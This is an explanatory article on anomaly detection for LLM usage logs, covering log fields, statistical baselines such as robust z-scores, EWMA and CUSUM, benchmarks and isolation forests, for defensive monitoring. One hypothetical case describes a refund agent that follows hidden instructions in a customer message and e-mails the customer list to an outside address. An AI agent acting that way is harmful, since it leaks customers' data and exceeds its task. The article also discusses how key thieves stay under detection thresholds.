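# Open-source anomaly detection for monitoring large language model outputs and usage logs

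## LLM logs and what counts as an anomaly in them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies that run one as a service usually log each request, recording the customer who sent it, the model that answered, the length and cost of the exchange, and sometimes the text itself. Anomaly detection methods learn from these records what normal activity looks like, store the result as a baseline, and give each new record an anomaly score that rises the further the record departs from normal. They don't need examples of each kind of problem, which makes them attractive for a service whose next problem may be one that nobody has seen before. Under section *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection* of an early security standard for LLM applications, operators should watch continuously for "unexpected spikes in usage or deviations from typical output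 patterns".

### One record, field by field

A hypothetical company sells access to several language models. Its service handles 200,000 requests a day from 2,000 API keys, the secret strings that customers' software uses to identify itself. One customer, an online shop, runs an assistant that can look up orders, and a shopper has just asked it where a parcel is.

Logging tools use different names for the fields in their records. *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* lists the names used by LiteLLM, a gateway program that sits between customers' software and the models, forwards each request and logs it. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the names used by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. A "span" is OpenTelemetry's term for the record of one timed operation, such as a call to a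 model.

| Field | Value | Name in LiteLLM | Name in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:03:22.1 to 14:03:23.4 | `startTime`, `endTime` | start and end of the span |
| API key | `7c1e…` | `user_api_key_hash` | none |
| Model | `shop-chat` | `model`, `model_group`, `model_id` | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Input tokens | 1,240 | `prompt_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
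| Output tokens | 46 | `completion_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| Latency | 1.3 seconds | `endTime` minus `startTime` | length of the span |
| Cost | $0.0029 | `response_cost` | none |
| Finish reason | `tool_calls` | no field of its own | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| Prompt | "Where is my order 58213?" | `messages` | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Output | "I will look that up." | `response` | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
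| Tool call | `get_order`, order number 58213 | inside `response` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |

Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. The shopper typed one line, but the input came to 1,240 tokens because the shop's software also sent its standing instructions and the earlier conversation. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the call cost 1,240 × $0.000002 + 46 × $0.00001, or $0.0029. The key appears as a hash, a scrambled form that is always the same for the same key, so the operator can recognise a key without storing the key itself. The finish reason is `stop` when the model finished its answer, `length` when it reached the output limit, and `tool_calls` when it paused to request an outside function. This request, called a tool call, has a name, arguments and, once the function has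 run, a response.

Some of these fields can mislead a detector. For streamed answers, which arrive word by word, LiteLLM's `response_time` field holds only the time to the first token, so a customer's response times would appear to drop sharply after a switch to streaming. According to LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking*, a request to a model with an incomplete price entry is still logged, but at a cost of zero. If the chosen model is unavailable and the gateway falls back on another, `model_group` changes, so the same customer's traffic is split between two groups unless the operator also reads the field for the model group originally requested.

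### Grouping by key, session and time

An operator can rarely learn much from a single record. Most of the useful numbers are computed over groups of records, such as requests per key per day, tool calls per conversation, or the average length of answers from one copy of a model in one hour.

The API key is the safest way to tell customers apart. Requests can also name an end user, but the sender fills in that field, and LiteLLM warns that people can avoid tracking by supplying their own user name. Keys in the example service average 100 requests a day each, but usage varies widely. The shop's key carries questions from hundreds of shoppers, while a small office may send ten requests in a week.

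The records under each key belong to sessions. A session is one conversation or one run of an agent (a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools repeatedly), and its trace is the ordered record of its model calls and tool calls. LiteLLM has a `trace_id` for the calls that serve one overall request and a separate `session_id` for the conversation. The `session_id` stays empty until the operator turns on a setting for it. OpenTelemetry calls for a conversation identifier only where the software has one readily available. An operator with neither identifier can use gaps in time instead, for example by starting a new session after thirty minutes without activity. That would work tolerably for the small office, but for the shop it would combine hundreds of unrelated conversations, because they share a key that is never idle that long.

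The choice of time window is a compromise between noise and delay. Two thousand keys over 24 hours make 48,000 key-hours with an average of about four requests in each, so a rise from four to eight may be chance. Daily totals are steadier, but someone with a stolen key can spend a good deal of money before the day is over. LiteLLM's daily activity report for keys and users records each attempt to reach a model separately, so an outage that triggers automatic retries can look like a surge in demand. The report also omits requests that never reached the log.

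### Logs without the text

Many logs contain no prompts or outputs. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* gives this as the default, and under the OpenTelemetry conventions, developers should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because the text is sensitive and bulky. *Content Logging*, from another gateway, Bifrost, distinguishes "metadata" (the model, token counts, cost, latency and status) from "content" (prompts, completions and tool traffic). An operator can keep the metadata without the content.

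When content logging is off, the logs still record the time, key, model, tokens, latency and cost, but not the prompt, the output, or the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry keeps the tool's name in a separate field, so an operator could still see that an agent issued a refund, but not the amount or the recipient. OpenTelemetry also keeps the finish reason, which LiteLLM loses because it stores it as part of the response. LiteLLM can also be set to omit the sender's network address, which is one of the few clues that can link separate accounts.

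Operators cannot recover the lost data later. According to LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings*, turning storage on affects only new records, so a team that wants a baseline for the wording of prompts has to start collecting them well before it needs one. Retention periods also limit how much history is available for a baseline. LiteLLM's documentation uses seven days as its example of a deletion period, which would leave only one previous Monday to compare with the current one.

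As a compromise, an operator can compute numbers from the text as it passes through and store only those numbers. A detector might store the length of an answer, the share of repeated phrases in it, or its embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LiteLLM and OpenTelemetry both make this possible. When an operator excludes one customer's text from LiteLLM's spend logs, other logging callbacks (pieces of the operator's own code that run after each request) still receive it. OpenTelemetry describes hooks that work independently of the opt-in settings and can send the text to a separate store with stricter access. Both arrangements still carry a privacy risk, since an embedding can reveal information about the original text.

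### Software for collecting the records

An operator can collect records inside the application, at a gateway, or in both places. To collect them inside the application, developers can add OpenTelemetry code to their software, and every model call then produces a span with standard field names. For an agent, the spans form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows one for a coding assistant, with a span for the whole run at the top and a span for each model call and tool call below it.

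The conventions are not finished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers of the old pages to a new repository for generative AI, which OpenTelemetry (2026) opened in May under the Apache 2.0 licence. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the repository was still labelled "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. The conventions instruct older software to keep producing the old fields by default, so two applications in one company may log the same fact under different names, and an anomaly detector may treat an upgrade as a change in behaviour. Wang advises treating the set of fields as a versioned interface and testing it.

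Using a gateway such as LiteLLM only requires changing the address to which each application sends its requests. The gateway can record the key and price for each call, for which the OpenTelemetry span for a model call has no standard fields. However, as Wang points out, a gateway does not capture an agent's local planning, tools that run inside the application, or any call that bypasses the gateway. An operator who wants to follow agents therefore needs records from the application as well.

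The records then have to be stored. OpenTelemetry demonstrates a trace store with the Aspire Dashboard, a free and open-source viewer that it recommends for local development and debugging. A detector needs months of history, which calls for a proper database. LiteLLM writes its rows to Postgres and, according to LiteLLM, each row by default includes a copy of the model's price entry, about 7 kilobytes long. For the example service, these copies add up to 1.4 gigabytes a day. LiteLLM never reads them back, and a setting removes them. Companies that already use Splunk, a commercial system for searching logs, can feed AI activity into it through open-source add-ons. Ziemiecki, in *Close AI Monitoring Blind Spots With OpenAI and Anthropic Add-Ons*, recommends also collecting the creation, rotation and deletion of API keys, which a log of requests alone does not show.

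An open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, including a competing business. A source-available licence lets people read the code, and often run it, but forbids some uses. The Elastic License 2.0, for example, bars users from offering the software to others as a hosted service. This difference may never matter to a company that monitors only its own traffic, but it can be decisive for one that sells monitoring. Some projects also mix licences. LiteLLM describes its gateway as open source but sells an enterprise tier with single sign-on and audit logs, which a licence key unlocks in the same software. In a 2025 copy of LiteLLM's repository, the code in the `enterprise` folder is under a commercial licence. The paid tier also includes ready-made spend reports by team or customer, although an operator who has the raw log rows can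 add up the same totals.

### Four events and three kinds of anomaly

Suppose that four things go wrong at the example service in one week.

Suppose an accounting firm's API key leaks. The firm sends about 100 requests each working day and none at night. Between 2 and 5 a.m. on Sunday, a thief uses the key to request 400 harmless translations, which he resells.

Meanwhile, a group of fraudsters starts using 40 accounts to write fake payment reminders. Each account sends about 90 requests a day, slightly below the average for the service. Together they send about 3,600 a day, or 1.8 per cent of the traffic.

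The company causes the third event itself, when an update damages one of the 20 copies of its main model. Each copy answers 10,000 requests a day. In 3 per cent of its answers, or 300 a day, the damaged copy repeats one sentence until it reaches the output limit of 4,096 tokens. Its other answers become a little shorter and a little worse.

Finally, the online shop has an agent that handles refunds. Normally it looks up the order, checks the refund policy and issues the refund. In one session it reads a customer message that contains hidden instructions, exports the customer list and e-mails it to an outside address. The export and e-mail tools are legitimate, and the shop's marketing agent uses them every day.

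An answer that repeats one sentence two hundred times is a point anomaly, meaning a record that is odd no matter who asked for it or when. The stolen key produces contextual anomalies, which are odd only for their time, user or task. Sending 400 requests in three hours would be unremarkable for the shop but is very strange for the accountants on a Sunday night. The agent's export of the customer list is also contextual, since it is routine in marketing but out of place in a refund. The fraudsters' requests make up a collective anomaly, which is odd only as a group. One polite payment reminder, or even one of the 40 accounts, would look normal, but the accounts resemble each other far more than unrelated customers do. The damaged copy's shorter answers are also a collective anomaly, because any one short answer could be normal.

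These labels depend on how the operator arranges the data, and much of the skill is in rearranging it. Dividing the accountants' Sunday-night requests by the number the firm usually sends at that hour gives a very large ratio that any simple detector can flag. Averaging answer length by hour for each copy of the model makes the damaged copy one unusual row among twenty. LiteLLM's `model_id` field makes this possible because it identifies the deployment that answered. Grouping by model name would mix the damaged copy with the 19 healthy ones and dilute the change twentyfold. Operators usually rearrange agent logs into sequences of event types, with the variable parts of each message removed.

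### Learning from normal records only

In one-class training, the operator teaches the detector what is normal by fitting it on records that are presumably normal, with no examples of anomalies. The example service might use all 6 million requests from September. But if the 40 fraudulent accounts were already active that month, the training data included about 108,000 of their requests, and the detector learned to treat false payment reminders as normal.

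Once the detector has the baseline, it scores new records, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score raises an alert. The scores have no natural unit, so those from different methods cannot be compared directly. They also are not probabilities of wrongdoing.

A classifier for known harms, by contrast, is trained on labeled examples, such as requests for malware and requests for harmless code, to tell the two apart. It is usually the better tool for harms that resemble the examples, because it detects what the operator cares about and can name the category. It helps little with the example service, where the thief's translations are harmless as text, the damaged copy breaks no policy, and each payment reminder might pass for a real one. The agent's e-mail, too, is suspicious only to somebody who knows that the agent was supposed to be handling a refund.

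The two approaches combine well. LiteLLM's log record has a field for the outcome of each guardrail, a filter that checks a request or an answer. The field has separate values for content that the guardrail let through, flagged or blocked, for a guardrail that failed, and for one that never ran. An operator can count these outcomes like any other logged value. If a guardrail blocks twenty requests from one API key in a day, after a year of blocking none, the key is worth investigating even if every block worked as intended.

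An anomaly can be harmless, such as an eightfold rise in the shop's traffic on the day of a sale or a customer starting to write in Basque. Harmful use can also look normal, since a fraudulent 150-word e-mail does not stand out in any field of the log if the account writes marketing e-mails all day. Reviewers can use anomaly scores to choose which records to read first, but they still have to judge whether those records show harm.

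### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, someone has to check a sample of records by hand and compare the verdicts with the detector's scores. Suppose an analyst checks ten key-days (a key-day is one key's activity on one day) and finds three true anomalies. The detector's scores for the ten, from high to low, are **9.6**, 8.1, **7.7**, 6.0, 4.4, **4.1**, 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.9, with the true anomalies in bold. A threshold of 5 flags the first four.

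| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of true anomalies that the detector flags | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Precision | share of flagged records that are true anomalies | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| False positive rate | share of normal records that the detector flags | 2 of 7, or 29% |
| AUROC | chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal record | 17 of 21 pairs, or 0.81 |
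| Average precision | precision averaged over the ranking as recall rises | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or 0.72 |

Recall, precision and the false positive rate depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises recall to 100 per cent, but the detector then flags three of the seven normal key-days. AUROC and average precision measure the quality of the whole ranking and need no threshold. For AUROC, the analyst compares each of the three anomalies with each of the seven normal key-days, giving 21 pairs. The anomaly at 9.6 outscores all seven normal key-days, the one at 7.7 outscores six, and the one at 4.1 outscores four. For average precision, the analyst calculates the precision at each anomaly's place in the ranking, which is one out of one at first place, two out of three at third, and three out of six at sixth.

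Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any data. Its average precision is roughly the share of anomalies in the data, which is about 0.3 in a sample like this one and far lower in a real log, where true anomalies are rare. An average precision of 0.1 would therefore be worse than chance on the ten key-days, but a hundred times better than chance in a log with one anomaly per thousand records. When anomalies are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are anomalies.

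## Statistical baselines for request counts, tokens and cost

The simplest detectors need only the metadata in the log. The operator totals the hourly requests, tokens and cost for each API key and compares them with that key's usual totals. Detecting stolen keys is the clearest reason to do this.

### What stolen keys look like in usage data

The cloud security company Sysdig spent several months watching attackers use stolen cloud accounts to call Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. According to its *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, the attackers usually sent a few hundred requests a day. On 11 July 2024 they sent 61,000 in three hours, and on 24 July they sent another 15,000. These two spikes made up almost 90 per cent of the roughly 85,000 requests Sysdig counted.

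In February 2026, a thief used a stolen API key to run up charges for a three-person software team in Mexico. Tom's Hardware reports that the team's bill for Google's Gemini models went from a usual $180 a month to more than $82,000 in 48 hours, and that one of the developers complained that Google had no "basic guardrails for catastrophic usage anomalies". VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* adds that an image model and a text model accounted for most of the spending. The team normally spent about 25 cents an hour, and the thief spent about $1,700 an hour, nearly 7,000 times as much. Any method in this section would flag that in the first hour if somebody computed hourly totals. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* points out that an operator who waits for the bill may lose hours or days. It also relays a finding by Unit 42, a security research group, that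 thieves connect stolen keys to proxy services, which resell access to the models at a discount. Many of the requests under such a key may be ordinary, because they come from the proxy's customers.

Thefts like the one in Mexico become public because the bills are so large. A careful thief's usage probably looks more like the months of low-volume use that Sysdig recorded, and a few hundred extra requests a day would be hard to detect on a busy API key.

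### The robust z-score

Suppose that the thief at the example service has a second key, which belongs to a travel agency. Between 10 and 11 a.m. on the last nine Mondays, the agency sent 30, 33, 34, 38, 40, 41, 46, 47 and 55 requests (sorted by size). The median is 40. The distances from the median are 0, 1, 2, 6, 6, 7, 7, 10 and 15, and their own median is 6. This second number is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The robust z-score of a new count *x* is

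z = 0.6745 × (x − median) ÷ MAD

An ordinary z-score gives the distance from the mean in standard deviations. In normally distributed data, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745 puts the robust score on the same scale. For example, a MAD of 6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.9.

If the thief pushes the count up to 90, the score is 0.6745 × 50 ÷ 6, or 5.6. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) suggests a threshold of 3.5, based on simulations of normal data with 10,000 samples at each of three sample sizes.

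The ordinary z-score is less reliable because one extreme value inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. If a sale had raised one of the nine Monday counts from 55 to 400, the ordinary score for a count of 90 would be only 0.1, but the median and MAD would still be 40 and 6. The problem is worse when the suspicious value is part of the sample. In a sample of ten, no ordinary z-score can exceed 2.85, so a threshold of 3 would never raise an alert. Iglewicz and Hoaglin demonstrate this with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers have ordinary scores of 1.87 and 1.91 and robust scores of 25.9 and 26.3.

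Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that input lengths have a long upper tail, with a few extremely long prompts. For token counts and costs, the operator can therefore take logarithms before computing the median and MAD, so that a rise from $1 to $2 counts as much as a rise from $10 to $20.

The formula also works for comparing machines instead of weeks. Suppose the 20 copies of the main model write 200 tokens per answer on a typical day, with a MAD of 4 between copies. The damaged copy writes 4,096 tokens in 3 per cent of its answers, which raises its average to about 317 even if its other answers are normal, and gives it a robust z-score of about 20.

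### Same-hour baselines

The score for the travel agency compares its count only with other Mondays at the same hour, which lets the operator catch contextual anomalies. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series*, a set of lecture notes, recommends computing separate scores for each season. For API keys, the operator can do the equivalent by computing a separate median and MAD for each of the 168 hours of the week.

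This needs a lot of history, because each slot gains only one value a week. Combining the five working days gives five values a week but may hide a regular Monday peak. Public holidays need separate treatment, or their low traffic will look like an outage.

The formula also fails for keys with regular idle hours. The accounting firm from the previous section never sends requests on Sunday nights, so its median and MAD for those hours are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. The usual fix is to set a minimum MAD. The thief sent 400 requests in three hours, or about 133 an hour, which scores 90 with a minimum of 1. But an accountant who works late and sends six requests then scores 4.0, which also raises an alert. Raising the minimum to 5 lowers the thief's score to 18 and the accountant's to 0.8, so only the thief raises an alert.

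Published traces differ in how regular LLM traffic is. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one platform and found daily and weekly cycles throughout the year, with the most traffic on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang et al., 2024) examined 10.31 million requests to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud over 213 days. Conversations followed working hours, but API requests came in irregular bursts. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the total volume of a marketplace with customers worldwide. *Prism* (2025) examined four production traces and found almost no correlation between a model's traffic at one time of day and its traffic at the same time the next day.

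These results mostly describe whole models or platforms. Usage from a single office probably has a steadier rhythm than usage of a model that thousands of customers share. An operator can check this for each key by comparing the MAD within the hourly slots with the MAD over all hours. If the two are about the same, splitting the data by hour doesn't help, and merging the slots gives the baseline far more data.

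### Small increases that last

A thief might instead add only ten requests an hour to the travel agency's traffic. This raises the count from the median of 40 to 50, which has a robust z-score of 0.6745 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.1. If the other hours of the day have the same median and MAD, and we ignore random variation, the score stays below the threshold of 3.5. The operator has to combine evidence from several hours to detect the theft.

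One way is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which, as *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* recounts, Roberts introduced in 1959 for industrial quality control. Each new average is a mixture of the latest value and the previous average:

E(t) = λ × x(t) + (1 − λ) × E(t − 1)

With λ = 0.2, the latest hour has a weight of 20 per cent, the hour before it 16 per cent, the one before that 12.8 per cent, and so on. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the threshold can be closer to the normal level. After the chart has run for a while, the upper threshold is

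mean + L × σ × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ))

where σ is the standard deviation of single values and L sets the strictness. With 40 as the centre, a σ of 8.9 and L = 2.938, the threshold is 48.7 requests. The thief's extra traffic raises the average from 40 to 42 in the first hour and 43.6 in the second. It reaches 48.66 in the ninth hour and crosses the threshold in the tenth.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the excess instead. In its standardised form, the operator first turns each count into a z-score and then computes

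C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Subtracting the allowance *k* every hour keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and the sum C never falls below zero. An alert is raised when C exceeds a threshold *h*. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each hour at 50 requests adds 1.124 − 0.5, or 0.624. The sum reaches 4.99 after eight hours and 5.62 after nine, so the alert comes in the ninth hour. Each count is first converted with the median and MAD for its own hour, so the sum can run through the day and night even when normal traffic changes.

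The CUSUM also estimates the new level and when the change began. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, estimates the new mean as the old mean plus σ × k plus σ × C ÷ N, where N is the number of hours since C was last zero. For the travel agency, this is 40 + 4.4 + 5.6, or 50 requests an hour. An analyst would start reading the log from nine hours back, when the change is estimated to have begun.

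The chapter compares three kinds of chart by the average number of observations before an alert. The first row below shows the average time to a false alarm, so a higher number is better. In the other rows, a lower number means faster detection.

| Shift in the mean | Single values, threshold 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
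| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA detect a shift of one standard deviation, close to the travel agency's 1.1, about four times as fast as a threshold on single values. The threshold is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so operators often run it alongside a CUSUM. The chapter also describes a head start, in which the CUSUM starts at h ÷ 2 instead of zero. This reduces the average detection time for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, with only slightly more false alarms. An operator could use a head start after replacing a stolen key, in case the new key has also been stolen.

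An average of 465 hours between false alarms means one every 19 days for a single key, but about 100 a day across 2,000 keys. These figures assume that values are independent and normally distributed, which is often not true of LLM traffic.

### Bursty traffic and the Poisson model

Many operators would begin with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that arrive at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so an operator can set a threshold without measuring how much the counts vary. For a mean of 40 requests an hour, the standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 59.

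However, the travel agency's counts have a standard deviation of 8.9. If they follow a negative binomial distribution, which is like the Poisson but has an adjustable spread, about 3 per cent of its normal hours will reach 59 requests. The Poisson model predicts 0.3 per cent, so the operator would get about ten times as many false alarms as planned.

The extra spread comes from requests that arrive together. One script may send a hundred at once and then nothing for an hour. Researchers measure this with the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Poisson traffic has a CV of 1, and burstier traffic has a higher one. *BurstGPT* (Wang et al.) models the gaps with a gamma distribution. Its CV is 1 ÷ √α, where α is the shape parameter, so an α of 0.25 gives a CV of 2. Over periods much longer than the gaps, the standard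 deviation of the counts grows roughly in proportion to the CV. A CV of 2 doubles the Poisson value, so the threshold for a mean of 40 should rise from 59 to about 78.

Measured traffic often varies more than a Poisson model predicts. Xiang and colleagues found CVs above 1 in several Alibaba workloads, and traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday. Zhang and colleagues combine a gamma model of the gaps between requests with a negative binomial model of the counts. In their data, the busiest 5 per cent of seconds carried at least 9.5 per cent of an hour's requests, and up to 18 per cent for small models. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic to most models was bursty and that busy periods tended to follow busy periods. If this persistence extends over several hours, a CUSUM will raise extra false alarms, because its sum grows during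 any long busy spell.

Xiang and colleagues found that traffic to two reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, was close to Poisson rather than bursty. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) attributes bursts to the way people use applications such as chatbots, but Xiang and colleagues' measurements suggest that software is more often responsible. In their data, role-playing chats were not bursty, and the general-purpose models probably received batches of automated requests. Measuring the spread for each key, as the MAD does, is safer than deriving it from the mean.

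Separate baselines for each key also help when a few clients dominate the traffic. In one Alibaba workload, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 per cent of the requests, so the total mostly reflected their activity. The largest clients' request rates fluctuated, but their burstiness and, for some, their input and output lengths remained fairly stable over 48 hours. Tokens per request may therefore be a better signal than the number of requests. For example, someone who steals a travel agency's key to resell translations is unlikely to match the agency's prompt lengths, even if they match its request volume.

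### Simple and deep detectors on benchmarks

The published traces do not mark which requests were abusive, so they cannot be used to test whether a neural network detects abuse better than one-line formulas. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks with labeled anomalies in time series, which are values recorded in order over time.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) argues that the older benchmarks created an illusion of progress, and reports finding no paper with forceful, reproducible evidence that deep learning outperforms much simpler methods. *Position* (2024), a critique of research on unsupervised time-series detectors, reports that almost all the recent deep methods relied on "point adjustment", often without stating it clearly. This scoring rule gives a detector credit for the whole of a long anomaly if it flags any moment of it. A detector that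 flags 5 per cent of hours at random has a 99 per cent chance of hitting a 100-hour anomaly at least once, and would then receive credit for all 100 hours. In the critique's own tests, simple neural networks and linear models outperformed the deep methods.

Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD in 2024 to correct these faults. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes it as 1,070 curated series from 40 sub-datasets, with separate files for tuning and final testing. According to *PaAno+* (2026), TSB-AD removes inconsistent labels and does not use point adjustment. The benchmark's test set for single measurements has 350 series, in which 4.5 per cent of the data is anomalous. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that classical methods and simpler deep methods outperformed complex deep ones on TSB-AD, both on single measurements and on several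 measured together.

Some later work also favours simple methods. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) uses ordinary linear regression to predict the next value in a series from earlier ones. For an API key, the operator could predict each hour's count from the previous 24 hourly counts and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) is more favourable to deep learning. It found that variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress a series and reconstruct it, did well on anomalies in the shape of a pattern, while general-purpose time-series models did not easily beat specialised detectors. An autoencoder might suit a key whose totals are normal but whose usage follows an unusual pattern over time.

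TSB-AD includes server metrics, spacecraft data and medical signals. Server metrics are the closest to LLM usage logs, but they don't include activity by thieves who deliberately stay below a threshold. The results justify starting with simple methods, but an operator can't use them to estimate what share of stolen keys those methods would find.

### Open-source software

Most of these calculations need no anomaly detection package. In Python, SciPy provides `median_abs_deviation`, and pandas' `ewm` method with `adjust=False` computes the EWMA as defined above. Operators who store their logs in Postgres can compute medians in the database with `percentile_cont`. A CUSUM takes a few lines of code.

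The textbook chapter uses two R packages for control charts. `qcc` draws CUSUM and EWMA charts, and `spc` calculates how long a chart will run before an alert. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) documents version 0.6.8 of `spc`, which is released under the GPL. The package can also calculate the threshold that gives a chosen time between false alarms, and detection times for a mean that drifts gradually.

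### Where usage baselines fail

Legitimate batch jobs can produce the same counts as the thief, for example if the accountants schedule 400 year-end summaries for a Sunday night. Nixon and colleagues saw regular patterns that they attribute to daily activity or scheduled jobs, as well as a heavy user who briefly tried many additional models, much as a thief might when testing a new key. Model launches affect many customers at once, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they can quickly redirect traffic and cause a surge. An operator can compare each key with the rest of the service, since a rise across hundreds of keys in the same hour is more likely to be a launch than hundreds of separate thefts. If only one key's usage rises, the operator may have to ask the customer.

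New keys have no history, so the operator can borrow a baseline from similar customers, preferably the median customer, because a few very large ones dominate the average. Even this baseline may be misleading, because in Nixon and colleagues' data, users who joined later typically sent longer prompts than earlier ones and differed more from one another. During the first weeks, a fixed spending cap is probably safer than any statistical baseline. The developer in Mexico asked for such caps, and for a temporary freeze until someone had reviewed the unusual charges.

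A baseline that updates itself can gradually treat theft as normal. If the thief with the travel agency's key raises the hourly rate by one request every two weeks, the median of the last nine weeks lags five weeks behind, so the current count is only 2.5 requests above it, a robust z-score of 0.28. This is below the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a year the key sends 66 requests an hour instead of 40, without average traffic ever triggering an alert. Comparing current traffic with a fixed baseline from a year earlier would expose the rise, but it would also flag many legitimate changes. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, for example, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred in a year.

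Some harm involves no unusual volume. The 40 fraudulent accounts and the hijacked refund agent at the example service would pass every test in this section. Totals over groups of accounts sometimes reveal such harm. Nixon and colleagues found one model whose users suddenly became active together, and suggest that related accounts may have been splitting traffic to stay under the platform's limits. An operator who counts new accounts per hour might notice such a group. Other accounts are slightly unusual in several ways, such as prompt length, choice of model and working hours. Finding them requires a detector that scores those features together.

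## Isolation forests and other outlier detectors on account features

The detectors in this section score several features together. They work on any table of numbers with one column per feature, so the choice of columns matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Most of them are more than a decade old and have free implementations.

### A daily table of accounts

Each night the example service can turn its log into a table with one row per API key. Four of the 2,000 rows might look like this:

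| Key | Requests | Tokens per request | Night traffic | Models used | Refusal rate | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 2,400 | 1,300 | 12% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.62 |
| Accounting firm | 100 | 3,100 | 0% | 2 | 0% | 0.35 |
| Travel agency | 420 | 900 | 2% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.41 |
| One of the 40 fraudulent accounts | 90 | 420 | 5% | 1 | 1.1% | 0.88 |

Night traffic is the share of requests between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. in the customer's own time zone. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model or a guardrail declined. Prompt similarity is the average similarity between pairs of the day's prompts, computed from their embeddings, where 1 means identical. An operator who doesn't store prompts has to compute prompt similarity as the prompts pass through.

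Rates from small counts are noisy. A small office with one refusal in ten requests has a refusal rate of 10 per cent, which would put it near the top of a list ranked by refusal rate. If the average for the service is 0.5 per cent, the operator can add one imaginary refusal and 200 imaginary requests to every key's counts. The office then has a rate of 2 ÷ 210, or about 1 per cent, while a key with 50 refusals in 1,000 requests still has a rate of 51 ÷ 1,200, or 4.3 per cent.

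### Scaling and peer groups

Several detectors measure the distance between rows, and in the raw table that distance depends almost entirely on the number of requests. The shop and the accounting firm differ by 2,300 in requests and by 0.27 in prompt similarity, so the difference in similarity has a negligible effect on the distance. The operator can give the columns equal weight by taking logarithms of requests and tokens and then converting every column to the robust z-score from the previous section.

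The median and MAD in that score can come from all keys or from a peer group, such as small offices or customer-service chatbots. This choice can affect whether a fraudulent account stands out. Suppose prompt similarity has a median of 0.45 and a MAD of 0.15 across the whole service. The fraudulent account's similarity of 0.88 then has a robust z-score of 1.9, which is unremarkable. Compared with small offices, with a median of 0.35 and a MAD of 0.06, it scores 6.0. Compared with marketing agencies, which send the same template all day and might have a median of 0.80 and a MAD of 0.05, it scores 1.1.

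Fraudsters can therefore hide by signing up as a marketing agency. Grouping accounts by past usage instead of by what customers say about themselves makes this harder, but it doesn't work for new accounts. Each group also needs perhaps 50 or more members for a stable median and MAD. For established keys, the operator can add columns that compare today's values with the key's average over the past month.

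### How an isolation forest works

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a row from the others. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, describe the standard algorithm before proposing a change to it. For the example service, it would run as follows:

1. Draw 256 keys at random from the table.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a random value between the lowest and highest values of that feature among these keys.
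3. Send the keys below that value to the left branch and the others to the right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each branch until every key is alone or the branch is eight cuts deep.
5. Build many such trees, for example 100, each from a new random sample.

The limit of eight cuts is the base-2 logarithm of 256. Ordinary keys usually reach it, and separating them further serves little purpose.

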